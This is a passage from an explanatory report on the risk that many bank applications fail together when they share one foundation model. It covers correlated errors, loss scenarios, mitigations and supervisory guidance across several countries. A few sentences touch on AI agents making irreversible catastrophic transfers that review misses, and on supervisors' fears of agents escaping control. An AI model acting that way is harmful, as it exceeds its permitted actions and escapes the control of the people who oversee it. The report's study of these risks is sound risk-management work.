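The index would be 1 if everything ran on one model and 0.5 if two models had equal shares. This bank is therefore slightly more concentrated than a bank with two equal models, even though it uses three models.

Squaring the shares has a statistical justification. If each model is equally likely to develop a defect, independently of the others, and a defect causes the same loss per dollar of exposure, the variance of the bank's loss is proportional to the index. The 70/20/10 split lowers the standard deviation of that loss by only about a quarter compared with running everything on one model.

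The bank should repeat the calculation for developers and for cloud companies. If one developer makes both Model A and Model B, its share is 90% and the index for developers is 0.82. If the bank reaches all three models through one cloud company, the index for cloud companies is 1.

The index can also improve while the risk grows. If the bank adds $5 billion of new decisions on Model B, the index for models falls from 0.54 to 0.44, but exposure to Model A stays at $7 billion and exposure to Model B more than triples. A risk committee should therefore see the dollar amounts next to the index.

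### Wrong, altered or unavailable

Exposure becomes an estimate of loss only when the bank adds a scenario. For a model that gives wrong answers, a simple estimate is

loss = value of decisions per day × days until someone notices × extra error rate × share of the value lost per error

Model A supports about $28 million of decisions per working day. The table applies the formula to three scenarios and uses staff hours for the rest. It assumes that an error costs 30% of the decision's value, that Model A's work would take staff 2,000 hours a day, and that the bank can spare 600 staff hours a day to replace it. All these figures are invented.

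| What happens to Model A | Further assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A fault lasts 30 working days | One extra decision in 100 is wrong | $2.5 million loss |
| A flaw exists from the start and lasts two years | One extra decision in 100 is wrong | $42 million loss |
| A version change goes badly, and the bank reverses it after five working days | Five extra decisions in 100 are wrong | $2.1 million loss |
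| Unavailable for a day | 400 hours of the day's work can't wait | Staff finish all the urgent work |
| Unavailable for a week | 1,200 hours of each day's work can't wait beyond the week | 3,000 hours of work are late |
| Unavailable for good | 15 people revalidate 140 applications on another model, at three person-days each | The last application returns after 28 working days |

In this example, the most expensive scenario is a small flaw that nobody notices for two years. Finding it in six months would save more than $30 million, so regular tests of the shared model could be worth more than a faster recovery from outages. Faster recovery would matter more to a bank whose applications mostly screen payments, where a one-day delay can be serious.

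The week-long outage is worse than five one-day outages, because much of the work that can wait until tomorrow can't wait until next week. After a short outage, the model can also clear most of the backlog itself. If the model is gone for good, the order in which the bank moves its applications matters a great deal. The same 15 people could move the 30 most important ones first in only six working days.

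A bank can't estimate from its own records how likely these scenarios are. By the 3/n rule used earlier for test results, ten years without a serious defect would show only that the chance of one is probably below 2.5% a month, or about one every three years. Nagaraj and Lee call this kind of calibration largely unsolved. They suggest assuming values and checking how much the answer changes when those values change. In the table, doubling the extra error rate doubles the loss, and doubling the available staff hours removes the week's backlog.

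### Whether capital or limits can carry the result

Banks hold capital against operational risk, which is the risk of losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The international standard formula for this capital is based on a bank's income and, in some countries, its past losses. Moving 200 applications to one model would therefore not change the required capital until losses appeared. A bank could still include scenarios in which the shared model fails in its own assessment of how much capital it needs, whether or not its supervisor requires it to aggregate model risk.

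The bank would have to choose the statistic carefully. In the earlier example, 200 applications share a model that has a 0.5% chance of a serious defect each month. Five or fewer applications fail in 99% of months, so a bank that prepares for the 99th percentile prepares for five failures. But the average number of failures over the worst 1% of months, which risk managers call expected shortfall, is about 63, because half of those months have the defect. Nagaraj and Lee prefer expected shortfall for the same reason.

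They also used a simulation with illustrative numbers to estimate how much sharing a model adds to the required buffer. A single AI agent needed a buffer of $2,245 to cover losses at the 99% level. With 256 independent agents, the buffer fell to $153 each because the losses averaged out. When the 256 agents shared a model, it fell only to $782 each, about five times as much. That is still only about a third of what a single agent needed, which suggests that their rule of giving no credit for spreading risk among such agents is too strict.

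The risk is also hard to insure. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that, unlike a hurricane, a fault in a shared foundation model has no outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity.

Capital can cover the $42 million loss, but limits on how much work each model does are more useful for keeping payments screened during an outage. The bank in the table could limit each model's urgent work to 600 hours a day, the most staff can do by hand. Model A would meet this limit in a one-day outage but not in a week-long one. The bank could also limit the value of decisions that rely on one model, and require the risk committee to approve any new application that would exceed the limit.

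### How much a second model helps

One way to use a second model is to have it check every case the first model handles. If both have an error rate of p and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong in p² + r × p(1 − p) of cases, as explained earlier. With 5% error rates, the results are:

| Correlation | Cases where both are wrong | First model's errors that the second gets right |
|---|---|---|
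| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 38% |
| 1 | 5% | None |

As described earlier, many of the correlations measured between different models are between 0.3 and 0.4, so a second model would probably catch more than half of the first one's errors but far fewer than 95%.

Software engineers had similar hopes for N-version programming, in which separate teams each write their own version of a program and the system takes a majority vote of the results. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately also fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor.

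The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were individually very reliable. In a million tests, six never failed and the worst failed about 1% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the number expected if failures were independent (about 126, as implied by the published test statistic). On two tests, eight programs failed together. Four of the programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give the wrong answer at a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not apply to other programs, and they did not conclude that voting among programs is useless.

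A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown how joint failures can arise without any contact between programmers. For each case, they considered what proportion of all the programs that people might write would fail on it. This proportion is the case's difficulty. For two programs chosen at random,

chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

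Programs therefore fail independently only if every case is equally hard. In the earlier example of 20 hard questions and 80 easy ones, the average difficulty is 20% and the variance is 9%. Adding the squared average (4%) to the variance gives a joint error rate of 13%, as before.

Under the same theory, a majority vote of three programs fails on a case of difficulty d with probability 3d² − 2d³, which is lower than d if d is below one half and higher if d is above it. In the example, voting reduces the expected errors on the 80 easy questions from 4 to about 0.6, but raises those on the 20 hard ones from 16 to about 18. The total falls only from 20 to about 18.5, whereas with independent errors it would fall to about 10. A bank that uses a vote of three foundation models on its hardest cases could therefore do worse than with one model.

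*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used 23 models from several developers and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed an initial screen of 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them. Using a different agent often didn't help. Among the 158 pairs of programs that came from different agents and each had some failures, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same tests.

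Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. More than half of the programs never failed, so a bank that could identify one would gain nothing from voting. The initial screen could not identify them, because the bad program passed it too.

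At ordinary error rates, a bank can measure how much two models' errors overlap. If each model errs on 5% of cases, 1,000 graded cases would contain two or three joint errors if the errors were independent and about 17 if their correlation were 0.3. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for very rare failures. Testing therefore can't assure a bank that two agents will never both approve a disastrous payment.

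A bank can also move half of its applications to a second model. In the earlier example, a defect made about 120 of 200 applications fail, and this happened in one month out of 200. With 100 applications on each of two equally reliable models, a defect makes about 60 fail, but either model can develop one, so this happens in about one month out of 100. The average number of failures doesn't change. The split is worthwhile if staff can cope with 60 failures but not with 120. If they can cope with only 40, it just doubles how often they are overwhelmed.

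### What retraining can and can't fix

Training several models might be a cheaper way to get different errors than paying several developers. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studied this approach when all the models have to learn from one dataset, and found that how well it works depends on where the errors come from. The paper proved limits on the chance that every model misjudges the same person, for example when all of them reject a good borrower.

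Some errors come from chance in the training process, such as the random numbers that set a model's starting weights. Retraining on the same data with new random numbers can help a great deal with these errors. Suppose a training method misjudges a certain borrower 10% of the time but, with the random numbers fixed, its answer for that borrower differs between two fresh datasets only 1% of the time. The theorem then guarantees that, for at least 90% of datasets, the chance that three retrained models all misjudge the borrower is at most 2.7%. Training the three models on separate datasets would lower that chance to 0.1%, but would require three times the data.

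Other errors come from gaps in the data, and retraining can't fix those. If the loan records contain nobody from a small group of good borrowers, every model trained on those records may reject that group. A dataset large enough to include one member of the group on average has a 37% chance of including none. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data. Cohen and colleagues warn that running several models gives false security in such cases unless the models are trained on independent data.

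These are mathematical results about yes-or-no decisions, and the paper leaves models that share a pretrained component to future work. They apply most directly to a bank's own fraud or credit models. A bank that fine-tunes three copies of a foundation model on the same records shouldn't expect them to catch one another's systematic errors, because the copies share both those records and the original model's training data.

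### What each measure costs

A bank has several other ways to reduce the damage from a shared model. None of them works against every kind of failure.

| Measure | Helps most with | Does little about | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second developer on standby | Outages and withdrawal | Flaws nobody has noticed | Validating important applications twice |
| Staged version changes | A bad new version | Faults that appear without a new version | Delay, and running two versions at once |
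| Manual fallback | Outages and withdrawal | Wrong answers that look right | Keeping enough trained staff |
| Limits on autonomy | Hostile input, and flaws that lead to wrong actions | Outages and withdrawal | Slower work and more human review |
| Keeping a function off the shared model | All of these failures, for that function | Applications that stay on the shared model | A separate model to maintain, perhaps with worse results |

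To have a model on standby, the bank first needs to find a reasonable substitute. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) combines public test results for 288 models into scores for 38 areas of banking. A bank could look for the best-scoring model from another developer, and the gap between its score and the current model's would suggest how much quality the bank would lose by switching. The evidence is thin for regulation and compliance, and some of the scores come from the models' developers, so the bank can only use them to draw up a shortlist. According to the paper, any fallback also needs its own operational, security, legal and risk review.

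That review takes a lot of staff time. In the earlier example, assessing a model version took 60 person-days and fully validating one application took three. If the standby model also changes twice a year, keeping it ready for the 30 most important applications takes 300 person-days a year, on top of the 600 for the main model and its 300 applications. Covering all 300 applications the same way as on the main model would take another 600 instead of 300. The bank should also send some real work to the standby regularly. It should reserve capacity there too, because the failed developer's other customers may try to switch at the same time.

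Staged version changes cost less, but each stage has to be long enough to reveal a problem. Suppose the bank moves 20 applications first, each handling 1,000 decisions a year. If the new version raises the error rate from 2% to 3%, the bank would expect about 23 errors in two weeks instead of 15, a difference that could still be chance. After a month it would expect about 50 instead of 33, which is much clearer evidence of a problem. With three months' notice from the developer, the bank has time for perhaps two or three such stages. The first group should include some important applications, since testing the new version on 20 tools that tidy up emails would reveal little about how well it handles credit memos.

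In the earlier scenario, a manual fallback would take 600 hours of work a day, or 75 trained employees who can leave their usual jobs at short notice. They will lose the skill if they never use it, so the bank could switch off an application for a day every few months and have them take over. This would also show whether 600 hours is realistic.

Limits on an agent's autonomy cap the loss from each mistake. For example, a bank might let an agent prepare payments of any size but send only those below $1,000. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a bank should prevent agents from taking irreversible actions instead of relying on review. In their simulation, review still missed a catastrophic transfer in 0.066% of sessions, which would mean about 660 missed transfers at a million sessions a year. Their proof that only prevention works assumes that reviewers can't stop such a transfer, and they accept that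 the proof weakens if reviewers can. Requiring an employee to approve a payment before it leaves is therefore much safer than having an employee check it afterward.

Separating applications that read one another's output can stop errors from spreading. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, a problem that would have reached 80% of linked agents reached only 20% when they divided the agents into four isolated groups. Separation doesn't change how many problems start, and the groups may have to repeat one another's work.

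Keeping a function off the shared model gives the broadest protection. The best candidates are functions that would catch the shared model's mistakes, such as fraud monitoring or a program that enforces payment limits. If a bank's existing fraud or credit model works well without a foundation model, keeping it may be the cheapest precaution, even if replacing it would save some maintenance.

### The case for one good model

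One well-tested shared model can be safer than many weak ones. Validators have limited time, and they will find more of a model's faults if they concentrate on it than if they divide their time among ten models. When the developer corrects a defect, every application that adopts the new version benefits. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* makes this argument for insurers and adds that users of a common model share its development costs. Joint errors can also fall when each model makes fewer errors, as the earlier comparison of error rates and correlations showed.

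Suppose a bank can run its 200 applications either on ten weaker models, with 20 applications each, or on one better model. Each weaker model has a 1% chance of a serious defect in a month, and the better one has a 0.25% chance. A defect makes 60% of a model's applications fail.

| | Ten weaker models | One better model |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per month from defects | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| How often a defect occurs | About every 10 months | About every 33 years |
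| Applications that usually fail at once | 12 | 120 |

The single model causes a quarter as many failures on average, but they all happen in the same month. It is the better choice if the bank can manage without 120 applications until the developer fixes the defect. The lower average does little to make up for an outage that stops payments or leaves customers without access to their money.

Relying on one model is also easier to justify for the risk of wrong answers than for the risk of losing access, because more testing helps a bank find flaws and work around them but doesn't make an outage or a government order any less likely. A bank could therefore use one model for most of its work and keep a standby only for the applications it can't do without. In the earlier example, keeping a standby for 30 applications would take 300 person-days a year. Running ten models would take at least 1,200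 person-days a year just to assess new versions, if every model changed twice a year.

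## What have bank supervisors asked of banks?

US supervisors advise large banks to assess model risk in aggregate, but that advice excludes generative AI. The OCC has since given its examiners a separate framework for generative AI, which does not require the risk to be aggregated. Neither document therefore covers the aggregate risk of a foundation model that supports 200 applications. UK and Canadian supervisors apply their model risk principles to AI too, and EU and Australian rules require banks to track the suppliers they depend on. None of these regimes gives banks a method for estimating how many applications could fail together.

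### What SR 26-2 covers

The three US agencies that issued SR 26-2 in April 2026 expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say a smaller bank may also need it if its models are unusually numerous or complex, or if its business goes well beyond community banking.

The guidance, SR 26-2, has little legal force. The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies say they will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it. In a footnote, they keep the power to act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. If an examiner finds that a bank has no list of the applications running on its shared model, the examiner can't fault the bank for departing from the guidance, and would have to show that the missing list amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. The supervisor would have a much easier case if a fault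 in the model later caused the bank to refuse loans illegally, but the harm would already have happened.

The agencies still call it sound practice to assess model risk for individual models and in aggregate. They say an effective inventory has enough information to manage risk at both levels. But they now describe keeping an inventory as common industry practice, whereas in 2011 they asked banks to keep one across the whole firm.

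None of this guidance applies directly to a foundation model. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because the technology is "novel and rapidly evolving". Many applications would also be hard to fit under SR 26-2, which defines a model as a complex quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates. A call summary, for example, is text rather than a quantitative estimate. The agencies also withdrew their 2021 statement on models used against money laundering, so neither document guides a bank that uses generative AI for that purpose.

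The guidance may still apply to a shared foundation model indirectly. Suppose the model extracts revenue figures from company accounts, and five conventional credit models use those figures. The credit models are in scope, and the agencies say a model's risk depends partly on the quality of its inputs. The five also rely on common data, which the agencies list as a source of aggregate risk. By this reasoning, a validator would have to test the extraction even though the foundation model is out of scope. The agencies don't discuss this case, so banks may read the guidance differently.

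In its bulletin on the April guidance, the OCC announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. Such a request asks the industry and the public for comments and usually comes well before any new guidance. It is unclear whether the agencies have issued it.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

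The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, is a guide for the agency's examiners. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, along with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term doesn't refer to machines more intelligent than people. Because SR 26-2 already covers older kinds of AI, the OCC considers the guide's framework more applicable to generative and agentic AI.

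The framework has sixteen components, including model risk management, third-party risk, resilience and testing. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, summarizes most of them. Several of the components would help a bank with a shared model if it chose to apply them.

| Subject | What a bank may do, according to the OCC | Possible use for a shared model |
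|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Link each use's permitted purpose to its owner, provenance, monitoring and continuity plans | Shows which applications share a model, if the bank takes provenance to include model and version |
| Risk classification | Consider interdependencies, along with consequences, reversibility and autonomy | Raises the rating of call summaries once the money-laundering team relies on them |
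| Model risk management | Adapt the scope and frequency of checks to how often a model changes and how far the bank relies on third parties | Supports quick checks after a version change, with full revalidation only where they find problems |
| Resilience | Test suspension, fallback and recovery for more consequential or autonomous uses | Prepares important applications for an outage, but may leave out many small ones |
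| Internal reporting | Include concentrations, along with incidents and significant changes | Puts the total that depends on one model in front of senior managers |

The OCC groups third-party risk with testing, documentation and internal audit under the heading of assurance. This suits a foundation model because the bank's main difficulty is getting evidence about a system that someone else controls. The OCC also suggests that a bank revisit its privacy controls when the model or its provider changes. If 300 applications share one model, a single version change could lead to 300 privacy reviews unless the bank does the common part once.

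The framework's main principle is that controls should depend on an application's consequences rather than its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps employees draft internal documents. The principle is sensible for comparing two applications, and it matches the earlier advice to limit what an application can do. It works less well for the earlier example of 300 low-rated applications on one model. An examiner who looks at the materiality of each use would spend little time on any of them, and would learn of their $6 billion total only if the bank chose to report concentrations or the examiner thought to ask.

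The OCC also lets a bank consider the degree of human oversight when it classifies a use. A bank could therefore keep rating the credit memo application as low-risk because a banker reads every memo, even though few banks measure whether such checks work.

The OCC says the framework may help a bank trace how AI affects its other risks, while "not inferring any requirement to aggregate SI risk". Examiners shouldn't treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks needn't define a separate risk appetite for it (a formal statement of how much of the risk they will accept). Banks should instead manage AI's contribution to risks they already track, such as credit, compliance and operational risk.

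There is a good argument for recording AI failures under a bank's existing risk categories. A loan that fails because of a wrong credit memo costs the bank as much as one that fails because of a banker's poor judgment, and the head of credit needs to see both. A separate AI department might also take responsibility away from the people who understand the loans. But if a shared model misreads negative numbers, the bank's reports will show slightly higher credit losses in one department, a compliance failure in another and some customer complaints in a third, without showing their common cause. The framework permits a bank to avoid this by keeping its existing categories and tagging each incident with the underlying model.

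According to Morrison Foerster, the framework also mentions that a board may establish an AI risk appetite. This is consistent with the statement that banks needn't have one, and it leaves the choice to each board. A board that wanted to limit how much work one model supports could set that limit in its risk appetite.

The framework imposes no obligations. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) adds that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use the document to assess themselves. Many probably will anyway, because they can see what examiners are using. Schroeder (2026) notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it isn't legally binding. The list of subjects may therefore have more influence than the disclaimers suggest, and a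 bank that expects questions about concentrations has a reason to count its applications beforehand.

The OCC discloses that it used AI to help prepare the framework and that a person then reviewed, edited and approved the text. It also expects AI to make bank supervision more efficient. If examiners eventually use the same foundation model as the banks they examine, they could repeat its misreadings, as a bank's own risk and audit staff might. The OCC plans to update the framework regularly, so it could address this risk later.

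### Guidance on outside suppliers

A foundation model is also a purchased service, and US agencies have separate guidance on purchased services, dating from 2023. On 11 September 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC, the FDIC and the credit union regulator proposed a replacement, with comments due by 16 November. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) compares the proposal with the 2023 guidance.

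Under the 2023 guidance, the agencies expect closer oversight of suppliers that support critical activities, meaning those whose failure could expose the bank to significant risk, seriously affect customers or have a large financial impact. A developer whose model supports payments, credit and customer service would very probably count as such a supplier. The agencies now propose to drop the concept of critical activities and have banks focus on the size and likelihood of potential harm. A relationship would be "higher-risk" if its disruption could cause a non-trivial violation of law, or if the disruption could materially harm the bank's finances and had a material likelihood of happening.

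The second test works poorly for a shared model. In the earlier example, where 200 applications shared one better model, a defect that made 120 of them fail had a probability of about 3% a year. A bank could reasonably decide that 3% isn't a material likelihood and classify the developer as lower-risk. The definition also concerns disruption, which describes an outage or a withdrawal better than a model that keeps running but gives wrong answers. The more general instruction to consider the size and likelihood of harm would also cover wrong answers, provided the bank thought to consider them.

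The agencies also propose looser expectations for record-keeping. In 2023 they expected a bank to keep an inventory of all its third-party relationships. Under the proposal, an inventory "may be useful", and a bank may decide not to keep extensive records of low-risk relationships, such as those for administrative or clerical tasks. A bank would presumably still record its contract with a large AI developer, but it might leave out a small vendor whose clerical software uses that developer's model, and such hidden uses are already the hardest to count.

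The proposal would help in one respect, because the agencies would recognize that banks can join a consortium to manage third-party risk, or draw on the work of outside auditors, consultants and standard-setting bodies. Twenty banks that shared the cost of testing each new model version, as suggested earlier, could cite that passage. Each bank would still be liable for its supplier's actions when the supplier does regulated banking work on its behalf.

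The final guidance would again be non-binding. Examiners would consider a bank's "reasonable judgment" about its own risks, and departing from the guidance wouldn't by itself justify supervisory action. An examiner who thought a bank had underestimated its dependence on one developer would therefore need evidence that the bank's judgment was unreasonable. Such evidence is hard to get because, as shown earlier, ten years without a serious defect is compatible with an average rate of one every three years.

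### State examiners and the questions regulators ask

State agencies have taken a different approach from the federal ones. In September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), published a playbook for inspecting AI. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes it as a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and notes that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

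Those banks are mostly small. According to CSBS's *2025 Annual Report*, the states supervise 3,472 banks with just over $8.38 trillion in assets, an average of about $2.4 billion each. They hold 33% of the industry's assets, and the other 21% of banks, which the OCC supervises, hold the rest. The OCC's framework therefore matters more than the states' playbook for the banks that hold most of the industry's assets.

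The playbook may still matter a great deal to smaller banks. The average state-supervised bank is far below the $30 billion at which SR 26-2 becomes most relevant. It is also likely to get its foundation model through a software vendor and to have few people who could test the model. With a standard list of questions, such a bank can ask its vendor for specific information, including which model the software uses. State-chartered banks also have a federal supervisor, so some could face two sets of questions about one application.

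Federal examiners were already asking about AI before the OCC's framework appeared. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that they had begun to raise it in routine examinations. By October the questions were more specific. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, describe three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, as asking whether banks:

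- deploy technology developed in China
- use AI agents to defend themselves against cyberattacks
- can control systems that are becoming more autonomous

Schroeder adds that regulators have asked what limits banks place on advanced models and how they monitor them.

None of the reported questions is about how many applications share a model. But to answer the one about Chinese technology, a bank has to know who developed the model inside each application, including those that vendors supply. It can then sort the applications by model to see how many share each one. The reports rely on unnamed sources and give only some of the questions, so examiners may well have asked about concentration too.

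Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the ECB are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, because supervisors fear that AI could cause serious disruption sooner than they had expected. An executive at a large European bank worried about major damage within six months. These fears mainly concern cyberattacks and AI agents that escape control. A recovery plan written for a cyberattack could also help a bank that loses its shared model, provided the plan doesn't depend on that model.

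### Rules for banks outside the United States

The UK's main document is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA defines a model more broadly than the US agencies do, allowing both the input and the output to be qualitative. A system that writes credit memos or call summaries can therefore count as a model, and the PRA did not exclude generative AI.

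The PRA expects a bank's framework to promote understanding of model risk both for individual models and in aggregate across the firm. It also expects a named senior manager to take overall responsibility for the framework. This could settle who may hold back a version change to a shared model, since the senior manager has authority that none of the 300 application owners has.

In SS1/23, the PRA also expects a bank to satisfy itself that a vendor's model has been validated to the bank's own standards, to check that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, and to monitor the model against the bank's own outcomes. A bank can monitor a foundation model this way, but it can hardly meet the first two expectations when the developer keeps the training data and most of its reasoning private. That may partly explain why so many firms in the 2026 UK survey had difficulty applying model risk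 principles to vendors' models.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. It applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. It has no size threshold like the $30 billion in SR 26-2, but institutions can scale their controls to their size and risk. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods and refers to "results" rather than quantitative estimates. One of its three intended outcomes is that institutions understand and manage model risk across the enterprise. A separate guideline, B-10, covers dependence on suppliers, including concentration.

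The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines in October 2026 that cover AI specifically rather than models in general. In its 2025 draft, the authority proposed that firms keep an AI inventory and rate the importance of each use by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. Reliance is a useful addition because a bank might rely heavily on an application whose individual decisions are small. But a bank could still rate 300 uses separately without assessing their combined risk. ASIFMA asked for more guidance on how risks build up along a chain of agents, which suggests that the draft had little on connections between uses.

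The European Union addresses the problem through binding rules on how banks use suppliers. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires every bank to keep a register of its contracts for information technology services, including which business functions each service supports. Before a bank signs a contract for a critical or important function, it must consider whether it would depend on a supplier it can't easily replace, or have several such contracts with the same supplier or closely connected suppliers. It also needs a strategy for leaving the supplier.

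Among these regimes' requirements, this register is probably the closest to the one described in the previous section. An EU bank could use it to list all the functions that depend on one developer. For critical functions, it should also show important subcontractors, which may reveal a foundation model inside a vendor's software. But the register is organized by contract and function rather than by model version, so if two applications under one contract use different versions, the bank will need its own records to tell them apart. An open-weight model that the bank runs on its own machines may not appear, since no supplier provides it as a service.

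Australia has a similar binding standard, CPS 230, in force since July 2025. Banks must identify the service providers they rely on for critical operations, keep a register of them and manage the risks they bring. A bank must treat a provider of credit assessment or core technology as material unless it can justify doing otherwise. It must also decide how to manage the risk from its suppliers' own suppliers, which often include the model developer when the bank buys finished software.

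Hong Kong's 2024 circular on generative AI is about protecting customers. It asks banks to keep a person involved in decisions when they first introduce customer-facing applications. This limits the harm from each application but doesn't address the risk that several fail together.

| Document | Generative AI covered? | Does it call for aggregation? | Vendor models | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
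| US: SR 26-2 | No | Yes, as sound practice for the models it covers | Understand, validate and monitor them | Not enforceable |
| US: OCC framework | Yes | No requirement; reports may include concentrations | One of 16 components for examiners | None for banks; a guide for examiners |
| UK: SS1/23 | Yes, if it fits the broad definition of a model | Yes, as part of the firm's framework | Validated to the bank's own standards | Supervisory expectation |
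| Canada: E-23 | Yes, through AI and machine learning | In general terms, across the enterprise | Covered; the bank stays responsible | Supervisory expectation from May 2027 |
| Singapore: AI guidelines | Yes | Inventory and ratings for each use, in the draft | Controls on third-party risk, in the draft | Guidelines from October 2027 |
| EU: Digital Operational Resilience Act | Not by name; a hosted model generally counts as a service | Of dependence on suppliers, not of errors | Register, contract terms and exit strategy | Binding |
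| Australia: CPS 230 | Not by name | Of dependence on suppliers, not of errors | Register of material providers | Binding |

The only two binding documents in the table deal with suppliers, and all those that deal with wrong answers are guidance or expectations. This is probably because examiners can check whether a register exists and includes a given contract, but there is no agreed way to measure how much one model's errors coincide across tasks. The binding rules therefore help most with outages and withdrawals and do little about a hidden flaw in a model's reasoning.

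The consequences of not following unenforceable guidance also differ by country. A UK or Canadian supervisor can criticize a bank for falling short of its expectations and press it to improve. In Singapore, how well a firm follows guidelines can affect the authority's assessment of its risk. The US agencies have ruled out criticism for not following SR 26-2. A bank in London that ran 200 applications on one model would therefore have to explain to its supervisor why it had not considered them together, while a US bank with the same applications would not.

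### Is the US exclusion a gap?

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes the clearest case against the exclusion. It accepts that the 2011 guidance suited conventional statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models had slowed thoughtful deployment, but objects that the agencies removed one framework without providing another. The OCC partly addressed this objection with its later framework, but only for its own examiners and without asking banks to do anything.

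The article also argues that banks shouldn't take the label "guidance" too literally, because the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule. But the office was applying the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress and counts some general statements of policy as rules. A document can therefore be a rule under that law without being legally binding on banks. Better evidence that guidance matters is that most large US banks organized their model risk departments around SR 11-7.

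Some politicians want Congress or the agencies to go further. In September, state attorneys general warned Congress about AI's threat to the financial system. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts them with the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

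Examination policies could matter more for a shared model than the wording of SR 26-2. In August the OCC and the FDIC finalized procedures that direct examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). For a bank with $30 billion in assets and $3 billion in capital, the $42 million loss from the two-year flaw in the earlier scenario would equal 1.4% of capital. An examiner might decide that this isn't material, even though the flaw affected thousands of customers. Before any loss occurs, the examiner has only an estimate that depends on a guessed correlation.

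Defenders of the current approach think supervisors already have what they need. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, acknowledges that federal guidance stopped short of rules but argues that examiners have tools to check that AI systems operate safely. The OCC holds a similar belief and so prefers to treat AI as part of existing risks. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, would go further, favoring a lighter regulatory touch for low-risk AI in a July speech that Campbell (2026) reported on in *Bowman*.

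Bowman's position is reasonable for a tool that tidies up emails, but for a shared model it is safe only if someone also considers all the low-risk uses together.

Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, takes a position between the critics and the defenders. Stanley says regulators have signaled that AI is changing too fast for definitive guidance, but argues that banks must face the risks anyway. Similarly, the agencies write in SR 26-2 that they expect a bank's own risk management to determine the controls for tools outside the guidance's scope. On this reading, a bank still needs a standard for the excluded tools but has to write it itself.

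Banks have mixed interests. The American Bankers Association welcomed SR 26-2 because it left room for responsible innovation, but banks also dislike uncertainty, which flexible principles can create when examiners interpret them differently. In *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), a May report on third-party risk management, bank trade groups called the 2023 guidance a strong foundation and saw no need for large-scale revisions. They wanted agencies to apply its principles consistently and fairly to banks and their suppliers, whose market power and complexity were growing. Four months later, the agencies proposed replacing the guidance. ASIFMA's fear of an unmanageable inventory in Singapore is about overly detailed rules, so not all of the industry's objections are calls for less guidance.

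The exclusion probably didn't end a widespread practice of validating every use of a language model. Xiao found that only two of 13 banks validated language models by default while the 2011 guidance was still in force, and that guidance had no exception for generative AI. Restoring it therefore probably wouldn't make validation of every use widespread. It might have more effect on aggregation, because a bank that had to justify its treatment of generative AI would at least need to know where it was using it.

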